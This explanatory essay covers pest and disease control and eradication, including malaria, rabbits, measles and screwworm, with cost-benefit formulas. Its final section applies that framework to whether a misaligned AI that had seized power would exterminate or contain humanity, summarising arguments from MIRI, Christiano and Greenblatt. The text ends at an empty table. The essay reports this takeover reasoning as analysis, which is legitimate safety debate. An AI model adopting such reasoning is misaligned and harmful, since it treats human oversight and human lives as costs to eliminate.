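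The damage was temporary. Crews returned to normal levels of treatment, and the count of captured adults in 2025 was 37,800, just below the 2017–19 average of 38,167 (Outdoor News, *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels*). In 2026 numbers fell again in four of the five lakes and rose slightly in Lake Erie, where they stayed well below the target (CTV News, *Great Lakes sea lamprey numbers drop in four of five lakes*, 2026).

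Lamprey control nearly lapsed again in February 2025 when, shortly before the field season, the US government fired 14 of the employees who apply lampricide. It allowed 12 of them to return in March, though several chose not to. By November it had reversed many of that year's funding cuts and the programme had full funding for 2026, but the Great Lakes Commission's *Trump cuts threaten Great Lakes Sea Lamprey Control Program* (2025) described the programme's future as uncertain.

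### Why malaria returns

Money and politics have interrupted malaria control far more often. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the literature for places where control had reduced malaria and cases had then risen for more than one season. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s, including Sri Lanka's epidemic of the 1960s. They then recorded every cause suggested for each resurgence, and most had several.

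| Suggested cause | Resurgences, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new dams | 44 |
| Resistance to drugs or insecticides, or another technical problem | 24 |

Programmes weakened most often because of a shortage of money, with 37 instances according to the paper's text and 39 according to its abstract. Complacency or poor management came next with 32, followed by war or disaster and by deliberate decisions to stop, with 17 each.

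India had an estimated 100 million malaria cases a year in the early 20th century and about 100,000 in 1965, after a spraying campaign with American DDT. The American supply then ended, India could not make or buy enough to replace it, and cases reached six million by 1976. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying supported by WHO cut the share of people infected to 2% or less. In 1957 the local government became responsible for the cost, which equalled the district's whole health budget, so the spraying stopped.

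Sometimes success led to the cuts. Foreign donors phased out their support for malaria control in Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood samples that tested positive fell to 1.7%. Six years later the share was 8%. In Zanzibar, Sheikh Karume ended a successful spraying programme because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". Fewer than 5% of people were infected in 1967, but by 1973 the figure on the main island was 54%.

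The counts of causes rest on limited evidence. Of the 273 suggested causes the reviewers recorded, only 45 came with any detailed analysis. Of those 45, 27 concerned weaker programmes and three concerned technical problems, so the better-supported causes show the same pattern. But the reviewers did not test any of the claims, and they caution that staff of a national malaria programme may be reluctant to blame their own work.

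The review includes only places where malaria came back, not places where funding fell and no resurgence followed, so it cannot show how often a weakened programme leads to a resurgence. Another of its findings gives a partial answer. Of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, only four later had a resurgence. This suggests that keeping malaria at zero is easier than keeping it at a low level, although those places may already have been easier to keep free of malaria.

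Malaria control can usually be restarted. In Uganda, cases rose quickly after a spraying programme ended, and *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that spraying worked again when it resumed.

### Rabbits and the viruses meant to control them

Control always leaves survivors, and the survivors are often those that the method affects least. Suppose a poison kills 90% of ordinary animals in each generation but only 50% of a resistant type. Resistant animals are five times as likely to survive, so their ratio to ordinary animals grows fivefold each generation. If one animal in a million is resistant at the start, resistant animals will be the majority after nine generations. Successful eradication avoids this problem because it leaves no survivors to breed.

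Lampreys have so far not developed resistance, but this is less reassuring than almost 70 years of successful control would suggest. They take about four to seven years to complete a generation, so they have had perhaps a dozen since control began in 1958, while mosquitoes may complete nine in less than a year. Caroffino and Siefkes treat resistance as a real risk.

Rabbits in Australia are the classic case of adaptation, because both the rabbits and the virus used to control them evolved. A landowner released about two dozen European rabbits in Victoria in 1859, and their descendants spread across most of the country. In 1950 government scientists released myxoma virus, which causes only mild disease in its natural hosts in South America but had killed almost every European rabbit given it in a laboratory. The first releases seemed to fail, but mosquitoes then carried the virus along the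 rivers of the south-east during the summer, and it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected.

Frank Fenner, the historian of smallpox eradication, and his colleagues then collected virus from the field each year and tested it on laboratory rabbits. These rabbits had never been exposed to the disease, so they provided a constant standard. Within a few years the most common strains killed between 70% and 95% of them instead of nearly all.

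Mosquitoes spread the virus after picking it up from sores on a living rabbit's skin. The original strain usually killed a rabbit in less than two weeks, which left only a few days for mosquitoes to feed on the sores. A rabbit with a somewhat milder strain might live for three or four weeks and infect many more mosquitoes. The mildest strains also spread poorly, because they produced too little virus in the skin. Strains of intermediate strength therefore became the most common, though they were still deadly.

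The rabbits also became more resistant, because those that happened to be resistant survived and bred. Fenner's team caught young wild rabbits that had not yet had the disease and infected them with a single standard strain. It killed about 90% of them at the start, but only about a quarter after the population had been through seven epidemics.

Rabbit numbers recovered in many areas, though rarely to their former level. In the 1990s scientists began testing a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, on Wardang Island off South Australia. It escaped to the mainland in 1995, probably carried by flies, and killed more than 90% of the rabbits in some dry regions. It worked less well in cooler, wetter places, where a related but harmless virus had already given many rabbits partial immunity.

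Rabbits have since developed some resistance to the second virus too, but this virus has not become milder. Flies can pick it up from dead rabbits, so killing its host quickly does little to limit a strain's spread. By the time the government released another strain in 2017, a new type of the virus had already reached Australia without an official release and was replacing the older ones.

Control remained worthwhile even though adaptation made it less effective. In 2013 Cooke and colleagues estimated that rabbit viruses had saved Australian farmers about A$70 billion over 60 years. That total depends heavily on guesses about how many rabbits there would otherwise have been, but the savings clearly far exceeded the cost of the research. Eradication was not a realistic alternative by Bomford and O'Brien's criteria. Relying on a virus means that researchers must keep looking for the next one,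 with no guarantee of finding it in time.

### Measles in the Americas

The measles vaccine still works as well as ever, but fewer people take it. In 2016, the Americas became the first region to eliminate the disease. Venezuela lost its elimination status in 2018 and Brazil in 2019. The region regained its status in 2024, but the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) announced in November 2025 that the region had lost it again because the virus had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months.

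On 17 November 2026, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status too. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), they lost it because the same lineage of the virus had spread without a break for 12 months or more in each country. The United States had been free of endemic measles since 2000. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports 5,412 American cases in 2026 up to 12 November, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. In 96% of the 2026 cases, the patient was unvaccinated or their vaccination status was unknown.

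7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports 58,213 confirmed measles cases and 82 deaths in the Americas as of 13 November. PAHO (2026) counted 14,891 cases and 29 deaths for all of 2025.

Vaccination coverage among American children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, which raised the unvaccinated share by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Suppose that measles has an R0 of 12 and that vaccination protects 97% of recipients. The average number of people infected by each case would then rise from 0.92, at which outbreaks die out, to 1.24, at which they grow.

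The real margin was probably smaller. PAHO says one person can infect up to 18 others, and with an R0 of 18 even the old coverage would have been too low. Unvaccinated children also tend to live near one another, so national averages hide places where the virus can spread easily.

Complacency is the usual explanation for falling coverage. Consistent with Philipson's argument, people have less reason to seek a vaccine when they never see the disease. In 2012 Cohen and colleagues presented childhood vaccination as a model for malaria programmes because it had kept coverage high even after the diseases had become very rare. The recent falls in coverage make it a less encouraging model.

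Complacency is probably not the only cause. The pandemic interrupted routine vaccination in many countries, and some parents refuse the vaccine because they believe it is dangerous. Those parents are not complacent, but they can stick to their decision more easily when measles is rare. The coverage figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

Countries can also reverse these losses by restoring immunity through vaccination, although people die in the meantime. To regain elimination status, a country must show that it has had no endemic transmission for at least 12 months. Canada has already stopped the outbreak that led to its loss of status. The United States must first submit a plan for ending its outbreaks.

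### What a small yearly risk adds up to

A programme with no planned end date has many chances to lapse. If the probability of a lapse is h each year, and years are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in n years is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

If control has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, the chance of at least one lapse in a century is 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

| Yearly chance of a lapse | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
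|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The risk of a lapse is correlated from year to year, because a country with stable institutions this year will probably have them next year. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be completely secure or to face a 2% risk every year. The average risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of a lapse within a century is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were 1% every year. Uncertainty about the level of risk therefore makes a long unbroken run more likely than the simple formula suggests, but such a run is still unlikely if every plausible level of risk is well above zero.

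Lamprey control has had two clear lapses since 1958, which suggests a yearly risk of about 3% and a 95% chance of another within a century. If each lapse costs $270 million, the expected loss is about $8 million a year. That justifies keeping a reserve fund and spare crews, but it is hardly a reason to give up on control, because the fishery recovers after each lapse.

Suppose control produces a benefit of $100 million a year and has a 1% chance of lapsing each year. If a lapse costs $200 million and control then resumes, the expected loss is $2 million a year, or 2% of the benefit, at any discount rate. If a lapse ends the benefit for good, its risk has the same effect as the risk of return in the break-even formula, so the present value falls from 100/r to 100/(r + h), where r is the discount rate and h is the yearly chance of a lapse.

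| Discount rate | Value with no lapses ($ million) | Value with repairable lapses | Value if the first lapse is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 2,450 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 98,000 | 9,091 |

The share of value lost to an irreparable lapse is h/(r + h), where h is the annual chance of such a lapse and r is the annual discount rate. If h is 1%, someone who cares mainly about the next few decades and discounts at 4% loses a fifth of the value. Someone who gives nearly equal weight to the distant future loses more than 90%, because a final lapse will almost certainly happen eventually and most of the benefit would have come after it.

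Most lapses in pest or disease control can be reversed, but a few cannot. Rats reached Big South Cape Island, off southern New Zealand, in the early 1960s and within a few years wiped out a species of snipe that survived nowhere else, a loss that killing the rats later could not undo. Other lapses can be reversed only at great expense, such as the recent failure of the barrier against screwworm, a parasitic fly.

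### When delay is enough

Some programmes are set up only to delay the spread of a pest that their managers do not expect to stop. The spongy moth, a European insect whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and other trees, escaped from an amateur scientist's home in Massachusetts in about 1869. It has since spread through the north-eastern United States and into the Midwest, and nobody expects to eradicate it from North America. Since about 2000, the US Forest Service and the states along the edge of its range have run a programme called Slow the Spread to delay its advance.

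The method takes advantage of the way the moth spreads. Its females cannot fly, so on its own it moves only a few kilometres a year. But people carry its eggs on firewood, vehicles and garden furniture, starting new colonies well ahead of the main population. As these grow and merge, the front jumps forward. Each year the programme sets tens of thousands of traps in a band along the edge of the range, baited with the scent that females use to attract males. When the traps reveal a new colony, aircraft usually spread the same scent over the area so that males cannot find mates, and a small colony may then die out.

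The moth had been advancing about 20 km a year. The programme has cut this to less than 10 km in most years, at a cost of roughly $10 million a year.

A simple calculation shows why delay can be worth this much. Suppose the front is 1,000 km long and a year's work cuts its advance from 20 km to 8 km. At the end of the year, 12,000 km² of forest that would have been infested is still free of moths. Even if the programme then stopped, the front would stay 12 km behind where it would otherwise have been until the moth ran out of new forest. If an infestation causes $100 of damage per square kilometre each year, that single year's work prevents $1.2 million of damage annually. Over 30 years, at a discount rate of 4%, that is worth about $21 million, twice what the work cost.

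A lapse does little harm to such a programme. If the crews miss a year, the moth gains 12 km, but the delay achieved in earlier years remains and work can resume along the new front. The programme doesn't need to maintain a permanent barrier or find every moth.

By the same calculation, slowing the moth is no longer worthwhile if it would fill the remaining forest within about ten years anyway, because a year's delay would not prevent enough damage to cover its cost. Sharov and Liebhold reached a similar conclusion in 1998 with a more general model of spreading pests. They found that as a pest occupies more of its potential range, the best policy changes from eradication to slowing the spread, and finally to doing nothing. Holding the front still was never the best policy without a natural barrier.

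## Screwworm and eradication behind a permanent barrier

A natural barrier, the narrow land bridge between Colombia and Panama, helped people contain the New World screwworm for about two decades. This fly, whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, once ranged from the southern United States to Argentina. A long campaign removed it from the mainland north of Colombia, then stopped at the land bridge. The removal lasted only as long as aircraft kept dropping millions of sterile flies near the border every week, so it depended on perpetual control, even though ecologists would call it eradication.

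Female screwworms lay their eggs on the edges of wounds, even ones as small as a tick bite. They can lay up to 450 at a time, according to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012). The larvae burrow into the flesh, which enlarges the wound and attracts more flies, and an untreated animal usually dies. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites a 1935 survey by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone. Ranchers employed people just to check animals for worms.

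### Why sterile flies work

In the late 1930s Edward Knipling, a USDA entomologist, had the idea of controlling the screwworm fly by getting wild females to mate with sterile males. Workers rear the flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. If a wild female mates with a sterile male, her eggs do not hatch.

Releasing sterile males works well against screwworms because males mate repeatedly but females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, consider this a key reason for the campaign's success. Dame, Curtis and colleagues (2009), in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes*, point out that the technique can also work on insects whose females mate several times,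 if sterile sperm compete well with fertile sperm. Screwworms are also scarce, with no more than about 200 females per square kilometre, so a factory can produce enough sterile males to outnumber the wild ones.

Suppose there are N wild males and S sterile ones, and the wild population would otherwise multiply by R in each generation. If the two kinds of male are equally good at finding mates, a share N/(N + S) of females mate with a fertile male. The number of wild males in the next generation is:

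R × N × N/(N + S)

Knipling's example starts with 1 million wild males in a population that would grow fivefold each generation without control. The programme releases 9 million sterile males every generation. At first one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 5 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 500,000 wild males. There are then 18 sterile males for each wild one, so the decline accelerates. The last column of the table shows the result if a poison instead killed 90% of the flies in each generation before they could breed.

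| Generation | Wild males, with sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Wild males, with 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 131,580 | 68 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 9,535 | 944 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | 62,500 |
| 6 | 0 | – | 31,250 |

Both methods halve the population at first, but the poison would need about 20 generations to get down to the last male, even if it kept killing 90%. The last few animals are usually the hardest to reach, as the goat hunters on Raoul Island found. Sterile males look for the remaining females themselves, and *Sex or poison?* (Alphey, 2023) calls the method "particularly good at removing the last, small, residual population".

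The wild population shrinks only if the share of sterile matings is greater than 1 − 1/R, the same formula as the immunity threshold for an infection. With fivefold growth per generation, more than 80% of matings must be sterile, which takes more than four sterile males for every wild one. In Knipling's example, a constant release of 9 million sterile males can therefore eliminate any population with fewer than 2.25 million wild males. If there were 3 million wild males, the next generation would have 3.75 million, and the ratio of sterile to wild males would keep falling.

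Factory flies perform much worse in the field than in this example. Gutierrez and colleagues roughly estimated their average efficacy at 1.7% by comparing the number released with the number their model required. In Mexico, only 10% to 31% of the wild females examined had mated with sterile males, which would be far too few to offset fivefold growth.

Wild screwworm populations in the tropics grow slowly, taking 54 to 139 days to double. If a generation lasts three weeks, the population multiplies by only about 1.1 to 1.3 per generation, so 10% to 24% of matings must be sterile to stop it growing. The campaign could therefore succeed with inefficient sterile flies if it released enormous numbers of them.

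### From Florida to the Darién Gap

The first full success was on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. Releases began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962, and officials considered the fly eradicated from the United States in 1966. But in 1972 the country had about 95,600 cases, even though the programme had been releasing more than 100 million sterile flies a week. Screwworms had survived the mild winter and flown in from Mexico, across a border more than 3,000 km long.

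The solution was to move the line south, where the continent is narrower. The last locally acquired US case of the campaign was in 1982. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991, most of Central America by 2000 and Panama by 2006. The line then lay at the Darién Gap, a roadless forest on the Panama-Colombia border.

Cold weather may partly explain the eradication. Screwworms cannot tolerate cold, and Texas had a run of cold years from 1976 to 1980. The ecologist Readshaw called the eradication a "grand delusion" and predicted that outbreaks would return with warmer weather. Gutierrez and colleagues agree that the cold helped, because it reduced the wild population and so increased the ratio of sterile flies to wild ones. But their weather model predicted large outbreaks in several later years, including 1991 and 2007, and none occurred, which cold weather alone cannot explain.

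The campaign cost more than $750 million. Guarding the Darién then cost about $15 million a year, shared by the United States and Panama. By one estimate, being free of screwworms was worth $796 million a year to livestock producers in the United States, $292 million in Mexico and $78 million in Central America. The total is nearly 80 times the annual cost of the barrier, so the guard cost g in the break-even formula was almost negligible, and the value of eradication depended mainly on h, the yearly chance that the fly would return.

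The barrier had to be a wide zone because a female that mated before flying in can still lay fertile eggs, and sterile males can stop only her daughters from breeding. Inspectors also checked livestock for larvae and restricted animal movement.

In 2016 a small breach of the barrier brought screwworms to the Florida Keys, a chain of islands, where they killed more than 130 endangered deer. Sterile flies and animal inspections ended the outbreak within months.

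### From Panama to Texas

Panama averaged about 25 cases a year while the barrier held, but had more than 6,500 in 2023. The government declared an emergency that July. *Of cattle and humans*, a review of the fly's return, describes its spread to Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala over the following year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Panama declares an emergency |
| November 2024 | First case in Mexico, in the southern state of Chiapas |
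| May 2025 | The fly passes a second defensive line in southern Mexico, and the United States suspends live cattle imports from there |
| 3 June 2026 | First case in Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | 116 animal cases in the United States |
| 12 November 2026 | 128 cases |

The first Texas case was a three-week-old calf with larvae around its navel. *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*, an announcement by the USDA's animal health agency, APHIS, describes a quarantine zone extending 20 km from the site. Aircraft were already releasing 4 million sterile flies a week in the area. The agency said all its models had predicted that the fly would arrive in 2025, and credited its work in Mexico and Central America with delaying it.

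Cases rose sharply in the autumn. The November figures come from *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) and *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026). The latest report, *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026), gives more than 100 new cases in November, over half of all cases since June. Gibbs's figures imply about 75 cases by 29 October, so the total at the start of December was at least 175.

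This is still tiny compared with 1972, or with the 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases that Central America and Mexico had reported by October 2026. The United States has had no locally acquired human cases in this outbreak. Mexico still has more than 1,500 active animal cases. Some American ranchers want the government to stop Mexican cattle imports again, but USDA has refused.

### Why the barrier failed

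Some of the proposed explanations for the breach account better for the fly's spread through Central America than for its escape from the Darién.

Smugglers take cattle north through Central America to sell in Mexico, avoiding veterinary inspections. The speed of the outbreak strongly suggests that infested animals travelled by road. The fly covered the roughly 1,500 km from Panama City to Chiapas in 16 months, or about 24 generations. Females in warm, humid places usually disperse about 3 km, although researchers have recorded 10 to 20 km. Even at 20 km per generation, the fly would have advanced less than 500 km in that time. Wind has carried screwworms up to 300 km, but in dry country. Cattle smuggling does not explain why cases first surged in Panama, because most of the trade starts in countries farther north.

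Another explanation is that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted inspections and surveillance in 2020 and 2021. The delay until 2023 is consistent with this, because the population must double about eight times for cases to rise from 25 a year to 6,500, which would take 14 months to three years at the rates measured in the tropics. If so, reported cases should have risen steadily before 2023, unless farmers and inspectors were missing most of them.

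Migration through the Darién had also increased, with more than 500,000 people crossing in 2023, some with dogs. Ranchers had been clearing forest for cattle on the Panamanian side. Both changes would have given the fly more hosts in the barrier zone, but nobody has measured how much either contributed.

The most worrying possibility is that factory flies had become less attractive to wild females after many generations in captivity, in which case releasing more of them might achieve little. People suspected something similar after the 1972 outbreak, but later genetic studies found nothing to prevent factory and wild flies from mating. Sterile flies also worked in Florida as recently as 2017. A combination of weaker inspections and more animal movement seems more likely, though the evidence is not good enough to show how much each contributed.

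### Too few flies

The shortage of sterile flies is the clearest reason nobody stopped the screwworm once it had crossed the barrier. A factory in Mexico had been able to produce about 500 million sterile flies a week, and it supplied the flies that ended an outbreak in Libya in 1991. It closed in 2012, after a smaller plant in Panama had taken over. The Panamanian plant normally made about 20 million flies a week for the barrier and could make at most about 100 million.

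During the original campaign in Mexico, aircraft released about 386 sterile flies per square kilometre each week. At that density, 100 million flies a week would cover about 260,000 km², half of Central America or an eighth of Mexico. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *New World Screwworm Moves Beyond Containment Threshold* concluded that once the fly passed the second line in 2025, sterile fly production was no longer enough to stop it moving north. *As New World screwworm reaches Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats agreed the United States had far too few sterile flies.

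The government is building a factory in Texas, due to open in April 2027, that will supply 300 million flies a week. At the old density, that many flies would cover slightly more than all of Texas. The planned cost is $750 million, enough to pay for the old barrier for 50 years.

Closing the Mexican factory saved money every year that the barrier held, but the barrier could then deal only with small incursions. The factory made 500 million flies a week and the barrier needed only 20 million, so keeping the factory open must have looked wasteful. The complete barrier lasted about 17 years, from 2006 to 2023. If the chance of a breach was one in 17 each year, and a breach cost only the $750 million for a new factory, the expected loss was $44 million a year. That would have justified spending up to three times the barrier's budget on preventing a breach. A single failure is very weak evidence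 about the true risk, but the calculation also omits the cost of dead animals and lost cattle sales.

After decades without the fly, most ranchers also no longer have the experience or tools to diagnose and treat it, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm*. Each case is therefore more dangerous than it would have been in 1972, because an unnoticed wound can produce hundreds of new flies.

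### Alberta's rat patrol

Another barrier, against brown rats in Alberta, has held since the 1950s. The rats spread west across Canada with settlers and reached the province's eastern border in 1950. Alberta set up a control zone about 600 km long and 29 km wide along its border with Saskatchewan, where rats still live. Every year, inspectors check farms in the zone, poison any rats they find and remove their shelter. They recorded more than 500 infestations in 1955 but have found none in some recent years.

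Alberta spends roughly C$500,000 a year on this work and considers itself free of rats, although some still arrive on trucks and trains. A colony sometimes gets established well inside the province. In 2012 workers killed more than 100 rats at a landfill in Medicine Hat before they could spread.

Rats on the Alberta prairies are much easier to stop than screwworms. They cannot survive the winter away from buildings, haystacks or rubbish, so inspectors know where to look. Mountains to the west and thinly populated forest to the north protect the province. A mistake usually leaves rats on only one farm, which gives the patrol time to correct it. Screwworms, by contrast, can breed in any warm-blooded animal, including wild ones that nobody inspects, and a female can cross several farms in her short life.

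One provincial government runs the whole Alberta rat-control zone, while the Darién screwworm barrier depended on cooperation between two countries, and its consequences depended on how cattle traders behaved in several more. Alberta law also requires landowners to destroy rats and bans keeping them as pets. Rats still turn up in Alberta often enough to keep inspectors in practice and remind residents why the patrol exists, whereas the screwworm barrier worked so well for so long that most of the people it protected had never seen the fly.

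Alberta's patrol has the advantage in both biology and institutions, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Its success does show that the risk of a pest returning is not necessarily high just because the barrier has to be permanent.

### Would clearing South America have been cheaper?

Continuing the campaign through South America and the Caribbean would have left no wild screwworms to guard against. Published figures for the benefits are better than those for the cost. By one estimate, eradication in South America would save $3.6 billion a year, and Mastrangelo and Welch cite losses of $1.7 billion a year in Brazil alone.

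The earlier campaign cost $750 million, which allows a crude estimate for clearing South America. The continent's infested area is perhaps four times the area already cleared, and prices have risen roughly threefold or more since most of that work, so the cost would be about $10 billion. Guarding the Darién costs $15 million a year, which has a present value of $300 million at a 5% discount rate. Adding the expected $44 million a year for breaches raises this to about $1.2 billion. Even if the estimate for South America is several times too high, clearing the continent would not have been a cheaper way to protect North America.

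The comparison changes if South America's own savings count. At the same discount rate, savings of $3.6 billion a year are worth $72 billion, so a $10 billion campaign would break even with a 14% chance of success if the benefits came immediately. If they came only after 30 years, their present value would fall to about $17 billion and the break-even probability would rise to about 60%. The true figure is probably between these, since each country would start to benefit once it was cleared.

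Geography would make eradication harder in South America than it was further north. The line shortened at almost every stage as the campaign moved from Texas to Panama. South of Panama it would lengthen as the continent widened, and much of it would cross the Amazon, where there are few roads and traps work poorly in dense forest. Starting in the cooler south would avoid this at first, but flies from Brazil could reinvade cleared land. Eradication can be difficult even on an island. Jamaica began releasing sterile flies in the late 1990s, and Mastrangelo and Welch still listed it as infested in 2012.

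As long as the barrier held, the United States had little to gain from eradication in Brazil, and South American governments would have had to pay for most of it or persuade donors to help. The breach has given North American governments a stronger reason to contribute, but they are currently using their sterile flies closer to home.

*Policy advocacy for eradicating screwworm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for eradication mainly for the sake of wild animals. It estimates that between 0.1% and 4% of South America's wild mammals have screwworms each year. Given the essay's figure of about 89 billion wild mammals, that would be between 89 million and 3.6 billion animals a year, though the population figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Estimates of savings for the livestock industry leave out these animals' suffering. If that suffering counts for much, the case for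 eradicating screwworm from the continent is far stronger than the livestock savings alone suggest.

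## Would a misaligned AI exterminate humanity or contain it?

So far, people have chosen whether to eradicate or control other organisms. Writers on AI safety ask what would happen if a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend, made that choice about humanity. If such an AI held power, it might kill everyone (eradication) or let people live within limits that stop them from interfering (containment). Because humans live only on Earth, eradicating them there would make them extinct.

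The choice would arise only after an AI takeover, a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The debate is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every ability. The evidence about what it would do consists of arguments, comparisons and personal guesses.

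### Four premises

Put in the terms of pest management, the argument for extermination has four premises:

1. As long as humans survive, they are a recurring cost or threat to the AI.
2. Killing them all would end that cost or threat.
3. The AI cares about the far future, so a permanent saving is worth a great deal to it.
4. An attempt is likely enough to succeed to justify its cost and the risk of failure.

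If all four are true, the break-even formula favours extermination over permanent containment.

Writers on AI state the first two premises explicitly. *The Problem*, a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, calls humans "a potential threat and competitor" to any superintelligence. Its main example is that people could build a second superintelligence with different goals. MIRI expects the first to eliminate all its rivals permanently if it has an easy way to do so.

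MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would be able to destroy humanity, which covers part of the fourth premise. It does not weigh the chance of success against the consequences of failing. That threshold comes from the comparison with pests, as does using a discount rate to choose between killing people and containing them. Writers on AI discuss patient and impatient AIs, but for a different purpose.

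The formula is also based on the assumption that the organism is purely a source of damage. Nobody planning a screwworm campaign had to consider whether they would regret losing the fly, but much of the argument about AI is over whether a misaligned system would have even a slight preference for keeping people alive.

### Why an AI might not leave people alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives two reasons why an AI completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life would kill them.

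One reason a misaligned AI might exterminate humanity is that people depend on energy and materials it could use for something else. There is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, but Soares points out that the AI could take the energy on Earth as well, as long as collecting it took less energy than it yielded.

Soares's second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could endanger the first even if people alone could not. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them permanently while they tried to defeat the monitoring.

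Only the second reason resembles eradicating a pest. In the first, people die because the AI takes what they need to live. MIRI compares this to builders destroying the crabgrass on a construction site without having anything against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, answers the objection that an AI with a whole solar system to use would hardly miss the Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts that the AI would give up very little by sparing Earth, which receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, could give away $77, about the same share of his wealth, and this does not mean that he will give it to any particular person who asks. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would likewise not spare Earth unless it wanted to, however little it had to give up.

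A misaligned AI might instead keep humans alive because it gains from trading with them. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky objects that this result assumes both countries will continue to exist, whereas a superintelligence could also consider what it would gain by using humans' land and energy itself. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but that work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed.

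In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, gives two main replies to hopes that a superintelligence would benefit humanity: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean the book's title as a warning, not a claim of certainty, like telling a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them.

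### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI would give up too few resources by sparing humans for that to settle the question. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month.

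If sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources, even a faint preference for human survival would be enough reason to do it. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most people do not believe in. A faint preference for human deaths would be equally decisive. He therefore thinks the debate should be about what an AI would care about, and that it is overconfident to assume an AI would not care about people at all.

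Soares replied that his essay covered only an AI that does not care at all. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to create an improved imitation of humans instead of keeping the originals.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI with many preferences might want to preserve people but also to edit them, much as a conservationist might want to remove the most painful parasites from nature. It might preserve people under the values of the 2020s forever, or interpret "people" so broadly that it devotes its efforts to worms. They conclude that caring about humans in the right way is "a small, narrow target".

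These examples are stronger evidence that humanity would not have a good future than that it would not survive. In several of them, people live on under arrangements that a pest manager would recognise as containment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats something similar as the default outcome. It argues that an AI that decided to keep humanity around would have no reason to do it badly, within whatever resources it set aside.

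Another objection is that an agent can care slightly about something without devoting even a small share of its resources to it. Someone who slightly prefers apples to peaches may never buy a peach. In a LessWrong exchange, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied that he meant an AI that would actually accept a small loss when a decision required it. He agreed that an AI might also have a preference for preserving Earth that was too weak to compete with the use of whole galaxies.

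Both sides agree that sparing people would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky himself calculates that all living humans run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They disagree about whether training would leave an AI with a preference that leads it to spare people, and no experiment has settled that for a system this powerful.

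### Guesses about how many people would die

Greenblatt's (2025) *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is the most detailed attempt to quantify the outcome. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people, on average across the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the figures illustrate his reasoning and are not measurements.

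| Cause of death | Deaths, given takeover | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
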